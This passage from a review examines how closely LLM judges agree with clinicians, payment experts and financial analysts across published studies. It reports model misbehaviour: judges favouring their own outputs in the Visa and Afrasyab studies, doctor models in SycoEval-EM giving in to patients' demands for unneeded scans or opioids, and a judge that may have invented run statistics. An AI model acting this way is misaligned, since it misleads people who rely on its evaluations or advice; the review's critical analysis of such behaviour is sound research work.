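The 800 readers were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They earned $12 to $15 an hour, and half of them finished in under 6.8 minutes. The researchers excluded anyone who took less than a minute. Each person judged only one explanation, so the researchers can't use the data to tell careful readers from careless ones or to see whether people improve with practice. Readers may also have looked for errors in different places. In the interviews for ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues found that some people checked the plan first, while others went to the key assumptions or looked for repetition.

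Unlike the answers to arithmetic problems, the labels for moral questions record what the benchmark's annotators agreed on, so a reader who rejects a "correct" verdict may hold a different moral view rather than have made a mistake. This affects the comparison between verdicts that match the labels and verdicts that contradict them more than it affects the comparison between flaws, because all four kinds of reasoning appeared with both kinds of verdict.

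Asking people about errors also prompted them to look for errors. Most chatbot users just want an answer and may read the explanation much less critically.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta," a fictional LLM that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer appeared either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

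| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answer was usually the more intuitive one.

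Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by 7. Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer but not much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Plausible explanations had the same effect on the LLM judges that Cai and colleagues tested. The increase for wrong answers without sources, from 78.2% to 82.8%, could be chance on its own, but the average increase over both conditions is harder to attribute to chance.

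People also rated the explanations about the same whether the answer was correct or wrong. When they saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions probably helped people reject the wrong answers, although the three questions themselves could also explain the gap. Most people still accepted the answers, whereas 69% of readers in the moral reasoning experiment reported an error when the reasoning contradicted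 itself. The materials were very different, but some of the difference may be because the moral reasoning experiment asked readers directly whether there was an error.

### Sources help, but few people open them

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and slightly increased agreement with correct ones, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The sources in the study were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues point out that chatbots' sources are not always so.

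Whether to show an explanation alongside the sources depends on how often the model is right. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are correct. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the answer was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so it helps overall if

6.5·*a* > 8.7·(1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is above about 57%. Most current models exceed that on ordinary factual questions. On questions as difficult for a model as these were for people, it might not, and those are the questions on which people most need to notice a wrong answer. The calculation assumes that people would react to a more accurate model in the same way. In practice, they might trust it more and open even fewer sources.

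## Medical answers: LLM judges compared with clinicians

An accurate answer to a patient can still omit the most important warning. Lay readers in the moral reasoning experiment seldom reported omissions. Clinicians are better placed to notice them but don't have time to read everything chatbots write, so developers would like LLM judges to look for them instead.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges do this on two collections of questions and answers. For MedExpert, one of the two, clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five language models answered each one. Clinicians then listed what each answer omitted and how serious each omission was. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild, and 34% of the 540 answers did.

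The other collection came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with grading criteria written by doctors. DeLucia and colleagues selected 1,281 laypeople's questions, and GPT-4.1 decided which of the doctors' criteria each answer met. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of them, and 77% of answers were incomplete. These "clinician" verdicts are GPT-4.1's judgments based on doctors' criteria, so MedExpert is the better test of whether judges agree with people.

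The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Each used a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist of points the answer should cover. On MedExpert, their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and GPT-5 Mini did best with the five-point scale. The biomedical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage over the ordinary Llama model.

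To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with these scores, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they chose answers at random. GPT-5 Mini with the checklist caught nearly every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only because it labeled nearly every answer incomplete.

DeLucia and colleagues also tried prompts that included worked examples and told the judge to look for missing information. On HealthBench, this raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama caught with the three-point scale from 4% to 47%. They attribute such gains to judges flagging more answers, and say that AUROC stayed flat. That was true for most judges, but Llama's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in this case. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score can't have an AUROC far from 0.5, so Llama's score with the original prompt probably understated its ability. GPT-5 Mini,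 the newest of the three, dates from August 2025, and stronger models may do better.

### The same verdict for different reasons

One question was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician and the LLM judge both found the answer incomplete. The clinician objected that it did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge did not mention this, but objected that the answer did not say when to stop and seek care, for instance after painful contractions, or which conditions rule out lifting, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

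This counts as agreement if only the verdicts are compared. But a program that rewrote the answer to fix what the judge found would still leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons in all 8,725 cases where a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete:

| Reasons for a shared verdict of "incomplete" | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same main omission | 24.6% |
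| Overlapping concerns, different specifics | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

A judge's reasons can differ from a clinician's without being wrong. The judge's points about contractions and preeclampsia look medically sensible, and a second clinician might have raised them too. We can't tell whether 24.6% is low because the study does not measure how often two clinicians name the same omission. GPT-5 Mini, which compared the reasons, was also one of the judges that gave them.

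The 24.6% may even be too high, because it almost certainly includes HealthBench verdicts from judges using the checklist. Those judges received the same doctor-written criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to set the labels, so they should find the omissions on the doctors' list more often than judges without that list. DeLucia and colleagues say they left these verdicts out of this comparison, but the published detection rates imply about 6,100 shared verdicts without them and about 8,800 with them, and the comparison has 8,725.

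When only the judge objected, it was usually to the absence of something the clinicians considered inessential. When only the clinicians objected, the judge had usually failed to identify the omission. With the three-point scale, the examples reduced these misses from 77% to 50% of the cases in which only the clinicians objected. But the share in which the judge identified the omission and treated it as minor rose by 27 percentage points, so the examples evidently helped judges find omissions more than they helped them recognize which ones were dangerous.

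### A wide range of results

Other medical studies are much more favorable to LLM judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83, in the 13 studies that reported it. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported it.

Agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, which reflects differences between the tasks as much as between the judges. The highest figure was for a panel of judges scoring multiple-choice questions based on treatment guidelines. Judges that checked 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays reached 0.89, and judges of mental health counseling reached 0.73. The lowest figure came from a task with four possible labels for how closely two biomedical terms correspond, where chance agreement is also lower than for a yes-or-no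 question.

Measured agreement also depends on how the experts' judgments are combined. In one study of medical summaries, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is very lenient because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches at least one of them and counts as agreement.

An LLM judge's performance can also depend on the wording or language of the material. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when validating medical concepts in their original form (κ = 0.78) but poorly when validating altered ones (κ = 0.24). In a global health evaluation, LLM judges did worse and cost more in Kinyarwanda than in English.

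These ranges exclude most of the 134 studies because they did not report the relevant measure, and researchers whose judge performed badly have little reason to publish the figure. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a separate review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three. They also cite an audit in which replacing an expert panel with one open model changed which of two clinical texts ranked higher in 41.7% of comparisons.

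Doubts about LLM judges date back to at least 2024, when a study by Szymanski and colleagues first appeared. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early result in which experts agreed with a judge 75% of the time about whether clinical answers were correct, and contrasts it with the much lower agreement that Szymanski and colleagues found in dietetics and mental health.

### Answers to half a question

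Clinicians need to recognize when they have too little information to give advice. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can tell if a model has recognized this. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models reply. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty, or asked a clarifying question.

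The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one or what the judges had decided:

| Rater | Replies rated appropriate | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
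| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | – |
| Afrasyab | 54% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | 0.47 |

All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. Whether the LLM judges were too lenient therefore depends largely on which clinician is right.

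The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, for a kappa of 0.47 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.68). Grok agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, so it would pass the usual test of matching the level of agreement between humans. But it approved nine of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. All four LLM judges approved 31 of the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

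Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have been applying two defensible policies. One is to ask for the missing facts before giving any advice, and the other is to give conditional advice while acknowledging what is unknown. In one conversation, the user's message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini said the question seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and gave a confident answer. GPT-5.5, as the judge, called this inappropriate, but a clinician might accept it as sensible safety advice. Someone would have to decide which policy the criterion should enforce before adding more raters could resolve such a case.

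The test material was also uneven. The 50 rated replies came from 33 different messages. Of these messages, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help. These faults don't explain the LLM judges' leniency, because it was greater on the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack information. The judges' average approval rate on those replies was 29 percentage points higher than the approval rate by majority vote of the three human raters, compared with 21 points higher overall. However, Afrasyab classified the messages himself and was one of the three raters.

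The choice of judge can make a model look less overconfident. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it rated 14% of them overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% overconfident. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient toward every model. Even after adjustment for this leniency, it favored its own replies by about 11 points, though 50 replies are too few to be sure of this for a single model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite another study, by Afrasyab, in which a safety instruction appeared to reduce unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points with one judge but by 13.1 points with a judge from a different model family.

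Clinicians disagree about more than such ambiguous messages. In the audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts of 124 consultations but disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion served as the standard.

### Did the model give in?

The best agreement in these studies comes from a question with an observable answer. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits in which a patient demanded care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for a strained back. One model played the patient and kept pressing for ten exchanges, for example by describing a fear of brain tumors or citing a supposed medical study. Nineteen models played the doctor.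 In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained why a scan was unnecessary, then ordered it in the third exchange. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused through all ten.

Three LLM judges classified each conversation by majority vote, and two physicians independently classified 95 of the conversations. On whether the doctor in the conversation had given in, the panel disagreed with one physician in two conversations (kappa 0.957) and with the other in three (kappa 0.936). The physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936, so on this question the panel agreed with each physician at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

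The result is convincing because both outcomes were common: about 45% of the conversations ended with the doctor giving in. However, the cases were probably clearer than usual, since several models almost always or almost never gave in.

Agreement was lower on whether a refusal was appropriate, meaning that the doctor addressed the patient's concern and explained the decision or offered an alternative. The panel's kappas with the two physicians were 0.874 and 0.771, compared with 0.895 between the physicians. The panel counted 53 appropriate refusals, while the physicians counted 47 and 42.

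The difference came mostly from evasive conversations, in which the doctor never properly dealt with the request. The physicians labelled five and ten conversations evasive, while the panel labelled none. One of the panel's three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had labelled seven evasive. No other judge used the label, so majority voting, which is meant to remove individual judges' errors, discarded all seven.

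*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder kind of encounter, in which an AI agent talks to a simulated patient and can also book appointments or manage prescriptions. For example, one agent might book a requested appointment without asking about symptoms, while another asks first, discovers a risky drug interaction and arranges an urgent video visit. Both agents use the booking tools correctly, but only the second gives safe care.

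To capture such differences, a jury of language models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety, triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) and workflow accuracy. The jury used 102 criteria that clinicians had helped develop. The same criteria apply to every conversation, so clinicians don't have to write new ones for each.

The jury's scores had 79% to 93% "adjacent agreement" with those of licensed clinicians, which matched or exceeded the clinicians' agreement with one another. Adjacent agreement normally means that two scores differ by at most one point, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale. A judge that always answered 4 would agree with every clinician score of 3, 4 or 5. The comparison with the clinicians' agreement with one another is more informative, because it applies the same loose standard to both. Vatanparvar and colleagues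 also revised the criteria repeatedly in response to clinicians' annotations. This is good practice, but agreement could be lower on conversations not used in the revisions.

### Which criteria judges handle well

A single agreement figure for a medical judge hides differences between criteria. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little.

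The studies by Peng and colleagues and Afrasyab both report Cohen's kappa, so their results can stand side by side:

| Question | Clinicians with each other | Judges with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model give in to the patient? | 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Was its refusal appropriate? | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Did it respond appropriately to missing information? | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.55 |

LLM judges did best where clinicians also agreed with each other. Anyone can find a scan order in the transcript, but judging whether a reply handled missing information appropriately requires deciding what it should have contained and how cautious a doctor ought to be.

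Bologna and colleagues found a similar pattern among physicians alone. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, three physicians to each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The figures below show their agreement after a correction for chance that differs slightly from Cohen's:

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
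| The answer is correct | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| It addresses the question | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| It communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated each sentence instead of the whole answer, because they can check sentences one at a time for false statements. Relevance depends on the whole answer, so they agreed less when they had to rate it for each sentence. They agreed poorly about risks with either method, because a missing warning is not in any sentence. GPT-4o, given similar instructions, agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another.

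Uncertainty about what makes an answer complete does not fully explain the low agreement on omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a fact from a clinical note, so they knew exactly what was missing. Eight designs of LLM judge distinguished the altered note from the original little better than chance, although they were good at detecting facts that the researchers had added or changed. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Detection partly recovered only when the judge checked the note for each fact in the visit transcript.

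That method finds omissions by asking whether each expected item is present, so it needs a list of what should be there. For a note, the list can come from the transcript, but an answer to a patient's question usually has no such source. DeLucia and colleagues had their judges write the list for MedExpert, with two clinician-written examples to follow, and the scores were no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.51). When the judges used the doctors' list for HealthBench, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.93. This measures only how closely they matched GPT-4.1 in applying the list, but it suggests that most of the difficulty is in writing the list. Developers would therefore do better to use scarce clinician time for listing what an answer must contain than for writing general instructions about completeness.

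Agreement between LLM judges and physicians can also disappear when the judges must pass or fail an answer instead of grading its safety. In a pediatric study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or a fail, the same kind of judge passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of different models did no better than the best single judge.

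For these reasons, developers need to validate a judge separately on each criterion. Bokov and colleagues did this for their benchmark of second opinions on difficult cases. They tuned a separate instruction for each of nine criteria against physicians' ratings of 80 cases, and held out 30 more cases for testing. They also told raters to give a report zero for factual accuracy if it invented a clinically important fact, so that fluent reasoning elsewhere could not make up for it.

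### Correcting a pass rate

The rearranged formula from Collot and colleagues that gave an estimate of GPT-5.2's true flaw rate also works for pass rates. If a judge passes a share *q* of all answers, a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, the true share of good answers is

*g* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that a judge passes 90% of a chatbot's answers, and that earlier tests showed it passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. Then

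*g* = (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.48 ≈ 0.83

so about 83% of the answers are good, and 17% are bad rather than the 10% that the judge reported. Clinicians who read only the answers the judge had failed would find half of the bad ones. The other half would be among the answers it had passed, where they would make up about one in eleven.

The correction requires accurate error rates, and there are often too few bad answers to measure *b* well. If the 50% came from a test with 20 bad answers, of which the judge passed ten, the 95% interval for *b* would run from about 30% to 70%. The true share of good answers could then be anywhere from 71% to 88%, even if *a* and *q* were known exactly.

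The problem is much worse when a judge hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If it passes 98% of good answers and 89% of bad ones, like the pediatric judge that did best on unsafe answers, the denominator (the difference between those rates) is only 0.09. A one-point change in the pass rate then changes the estimated share of good answers by about 11 points. A pass rate of 97% would mean that 89% of the answers are good, and a pass rate of 90% that only 11% are.

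Error rates also have to come from the same kind of answers. The figures that DeLucia and colleagues published for GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale show how far they can shift:

| Answers passed by GPT-5 Mini | HealthBench | MedExpert |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | about 63% | about 11% |
| Incomplete answers | 32% | 7% |
| All answers | about 39% | about 10% |

The judge used the same model and prompt on both datasets but was far stricter on MedExpert. Correcting the MedExpert pass rate with error rates measured on HealthBench would have given (0.10 − 0.32) / (0.63 − 0.32), or about −70%, while the true share of complete answers was 66%. A negative share is obviously wrong, but a smaller shift in the judge's error rates would have produced a believable wrong number. Clinicians therefore need to label a fresh random sample, including answers the judge passed, whenever the questions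 or the chatbot change.

The corrected pass rate also depends on which clinician's judgments are treated as correct, and the formula can't settle that choice. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the 200 replies. It passed 25 of the 26 replies that the stricter clinician judged good and 17 of the 24 that clinician judged bad, which gives a corrected rate of 52%. It passed 33 of the 35 replies that the more lenient clinician judged good and 9 of the 15 that clinician judged bad, which gives a corrected rate of 70%.

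## Finance: LLM judges compared with payment and investment professionals

Clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was, which made it hard to tell when an LLM judge was wrong. Finance has evidence besides expert opinion. A payment network can compare claims about risky merchants with its transaction records, and an investor can compare a forecast with a company's later results.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied merchant risk at the payment company Visa. Payment networks give every merchant a category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores. Some categories cause more trouble than others through fraud, returns and chargebacks (payments a bank reverses after a customer disputes them).

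Five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar) each wrote five short rationales, one for each risk level from very low to very high. Each rationale had to cover business-model stability, regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks, and name three typical merchant categories. For very low risk, Claude named grocery stores, pharmacies and service stations, and described their chargebacks as "virtually non-existent." The models had a public list of category names but no transaction data.

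The same five models then judged each set of rationales, including their own. They scored accuracy, quality of the rationale, consistency across risk levels, completeness and practical use from 0 to 10, and the final score is the average of these five scores. Each judge scored every set ten times with the authors named and ten times with labels such as "Expert 3" in place of the names.

### Measuring self-scoring bias

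The study compares each judge with the average of the other four. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score that judge *i* gives to model *j*'s rationales, the judge's deviation is

*b*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ − (average of the other four judges' scores for *j*)

A judge's self-scoring bias is the score it gives its own rationales minus the average score the other judges give them. Grok gave its own rationales 9.08. The other judges gave them 8.30, 8.76, 8.32 and 8.10, an average of 8.37, so Grok's bias is 9.08 − 8.37 = +0.71. Including Grok's own score would have raised the average and reduced the bias to +0.57.

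| Judge | Own score | Other judges' average | Bias, authors named | Bias, authors hidden | Average deviation on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.14 |

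The published scores with authors named suggest that GPT-5.1 and Claude rated their own work low because they were strict with everyone. Wang and colleagues instead describe the two models as self-critical and compare them to people with imposter syndrome. The last column, calculated from those scores, subtracts how strict each judge was overall. This leaves a bias of −0.12 for GPT-5.1 and −0.05 for Claude, but +0.57 for Grok and +0.63 for Gemini. The evidence that some models favor their own work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that others underrate theirs.

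The study also suggests that weaker models overrate themselves and stronger ones underrate themselves. Some of this pattern results from the measure itself, which subtracts the other judges' scores. This makes a negative bias more likely for models the other judges rate highly and a positive bias more likely for models they rate poorly.

Three of the 25 published totals with authors named don't equal the average of their five criteria. For example, Perplexity's criterion scores for Gemini average 8.18, but the published total is 8.58. Recalculating the totals raises Gemini's bias to +0.87. It also slightly increases the self-criticism of GPT-5.1 (−0.24) and Claude (−0.17) once their strictness is subtracted, but this is still much smaller than the favoritism of the other two.

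### Hiding the authors

Hiding which model wrote each text reduced the size of the biases by 25.8% on average, and none changed direction. Gemini lowered its own score from 9.34 to 9.16, which is consistent with judges favoring themselves less when they don't know which text is theirs. But Claude gave itself 9.08 both times, and its bias fell by half only because the other judges scored it slightly lower. Grok's bias also fell because the other judges scored it higher, although its own score rose a little.

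Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining biases could come from judges recognizing their own style even without a name. Testing this would require rewriting each rationale in another model's style and checking whether the bias depends on the style or the content.

It is also unclear whether the judges made ten separate assessments. The published algorithm runs each judge ten times, but the prompt has the judge carry out ten runs itself and report their average and standard deviation. A model that did this in a single response could have made up plausible figures.

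GPT-5.1 must have awarded fractions of a point when it scored Claude's completeness, although the rubric doesn't mention them. The rubric gives one point for each of the five topics at each of the five risk levels, then converts the total out of 25 to a score out of 10. The highest scores a single run can produce are therefore 10, 9.6 and 9.2. Ten such scores that average 9.8 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.2, but GPT-5.1's scores averaged 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

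### Checking completeness by counting

Completeness is also the only criterion that anyone can check by counting. Gemini's rationales mention all five topics at all five levels, so they should score 10. When the judges were told which model wrote each rationale, Gemini and Claude gave Gemini's rationales 10, Grok gave them 9.8, GPT-5.1 gave them 9.4 and Perplexity gave them 7.4.

Perplexity's rationale for low-risk merchants doesn't mention chargebacks, so its set of rationales should score no more than 9.6. Gemini gave the set exactly 9.6 in both conditions. With the authors hidden, Claude gave it 10 in all ten runs, so its scores were consistent but too high.

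### Scores compared with payment experts

Comparing the judges with each other can't reveal leniency they all share. If every judge scored every text two points too high, all the deviations would be zero. Wang and colleagues therefore asked 26 payment professionals to score the same rationales on the same criteria, without knowing which model had written them.

| Author of the rationales | 26 experts | Five LLM judges | Difference |
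|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 9.33 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.72 | +0.52 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.51 | +0.46 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.35 | +0.62 |

On average, the LLM judges scored the rationales 0.46 points higher than the experts did. The strictest judges were closest to the experts. Claude's scores averaged 0.24 points above the experts' and GPT-5.1's 0.27, compared with almost 0.7 for Grok and Gemini.

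Together, the judges ranked the five models in the same order as the experts. The three judges with a positive self-scoring bias each ranked themselves one place higher than the experts did: Gemini second instead of third, Grok third instead of fourth, and Perplexity fourth instead of fifth. GPT-5.1 and Claude ranked themselves the same as the experts did.

The judges' leniency matters more when a company sets a passing score. With a required average of 8, the experts would reject Perplexity's rationales and the judges would accept all five sets. Subtracting 0.46 from every judge score would fix this case, but that correction comes from the same five sets, so it may not hold for another model or a different kind of financial text.

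### What the transaction data can validate

Wang and colleagues then compared the models' work with four years of worldwide transaction data. The models had named 39 different merchant categories in total. For each category, the researchers combined measures of fraud, chargebacks, returns and similar problems into one risk score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the risk levels a model had assigned to its categories and those categories' risk scores:

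| Model | Correlation with transaction risk | Rank by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.61 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.49 | 5 |

The first four correlations are statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues say the data confirm that their framework captures real differences in the quality of the rationales. But the calculation uses only the category codes and the risk levels from 1 to 5. The correlations would be the same if every rationale were replaced with random words and the categories were left in place, or if every judge had given the opposite scores.

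The check therefore validates the risk rankings, but only roughly. Each model assigned just 15 categories, so the 95% interval for Claude's 0.77 is about 0.4 to 0.9 and overlaps all the other models' intervals. The models also chose their own categories, so the test was easier for a model that named casinos and grocery stores than for one that named less obvious examples. Having all five models rate the same 39 categories would have been fairer.

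The transaction data could indirectly support the judges' ratings if models with better-rated rationales also ranked risk better. Claude came first and Perplexity last on both measures, but GPT-5.1 was second with the experts and the judges and fourth on the transaction data. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.70, but with only five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

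The researchers could have used Visa's data to test the rationales much more directly. The rationales make separate claims about fraud, returns and chargebacks, and the researchers had data on each before combining them. They could have checked, for instance, whether chargebacks are almost unknown at the merchants Claude named. They could then have compared a judge's accuracy scores with the share of claims that were true.

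### Ranking investment reports

In investment research, judges score much longer texts. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, evaluates deep research agents, AI systems that search for information over many steps and write a report. More than 30 financial experts scored reports from five agents, and each expert chose up to five questions in their own field. LLM judges scored the same reports out of 100, using a rubric that experts had helped write for each question.

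| Comparison | Rank correlation | Agreement on which of two reports is better | Average gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.638 | 71.1% | 15.4 points |
| Experts with LLM judges | 0.643 | 72.9% | 12.2 points |
| LLM judges with each other | 0.662 | 73.3% | 5.8 points |

These judges pass the usual test of the human ceiling. But Li and colleagues had first removed cases in which the experts' scores had a negative intraclass correlation, meaning the experts agreed less than expected by chance. That left 36 sets of scores from 25 experts on 15 questions. This filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes reports on which competent analysts really disagree. The experts' agreement on ordinary reports is probably lower than 0.638, and the judges' agreement with them may be lower too.

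The gap between judges and experts (12.2 points) was smaller than the gap between experts (15.4), but this doesn't show that the judges were more accurate. If two experts give a report 60 and 90, a judge that gives it 75 is 15 points from each, while the experts are 30 points apart. A judge that gave every report 75 would often get the same advantage without distinguishing between reports.

Li and colleagues also call the judges' close agreement with each other "super-human scoring stability." Such agreement is evidence of reliability, but judges that share a bias will also agree closely.

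### Why rankings can agree when scores don't

A score depends on the quality of the report and on how strict the rater is:

score = quality − strictness + random error

Strictness lowers all of a rater's scores equally, so it doesn't affect how the rater ranks the reports. The judges of the payment rationales, for example, were too lenient but ranked the models correctly.

This works only if the same rater scores all the reports and is equally strict with each. Self-scoring bias violates the second condition because the judge is more lenient with its own reports. Rankings are also unreliable when the reports are so close in quality that random error decides the order.

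A study from JPMorganChase seems to show the difference between ranking and scoring in a single judge. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, had eight experts grade 32 reports on large US companies, written by four deep research agents. At least two experts graded each report as poor, fair, good or excellent for comprehensiveness, coherence, the quality of its assumptions and analytical depth. Three LLM judges received the same guidance:

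| Judge | Agreement with experts | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.15 |

Gemini's grades matched the experts' far less often than GPT-5's did, although Gemini's rank correlation was only a little lower. This would happen if Gemini ordered the reports almost as well but graded them more strictly or leniently. Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on both measures, and its grades never matched the experts' on Perplexity's reports.

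The researchers chose GPT-5 as their judge because of these results, so its 80% may be slightly too high. They also give no comparable figure for agreement between the experts, so it is hard to say how good 80% is.

Rankings were also steadier than scores in *CNFinBench*, a benchmark of 29 kinds of financial task. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) reworded the judges' prompts. Scores changed by 3.6 points on average, but the median rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.96. Different judges also ranked the models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.80. But the 22 models in the benchmark differ so much that many are easy to rank. Their scores for writing database queries, for instance, ranged from 0 to 89.6.

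Three financial experts checked a tenth of the samples that needed a judge. Their average kappa with the LLM judges was 0.74, which is good agreement. The average covers tasks as different as planning a series of software calls and explaining financial regulations, so it may hide large differences between criteria, as in medicine.

Ding and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges and did not let a model judge its own answers, a sensible precaution given the scores Gemini and Grok gave themselves. The judges could still have favored related models, since one judge was the largest Qwen3 model and two smaller Qwen3 models were among those tested.

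### Good reports and accurate forecasts

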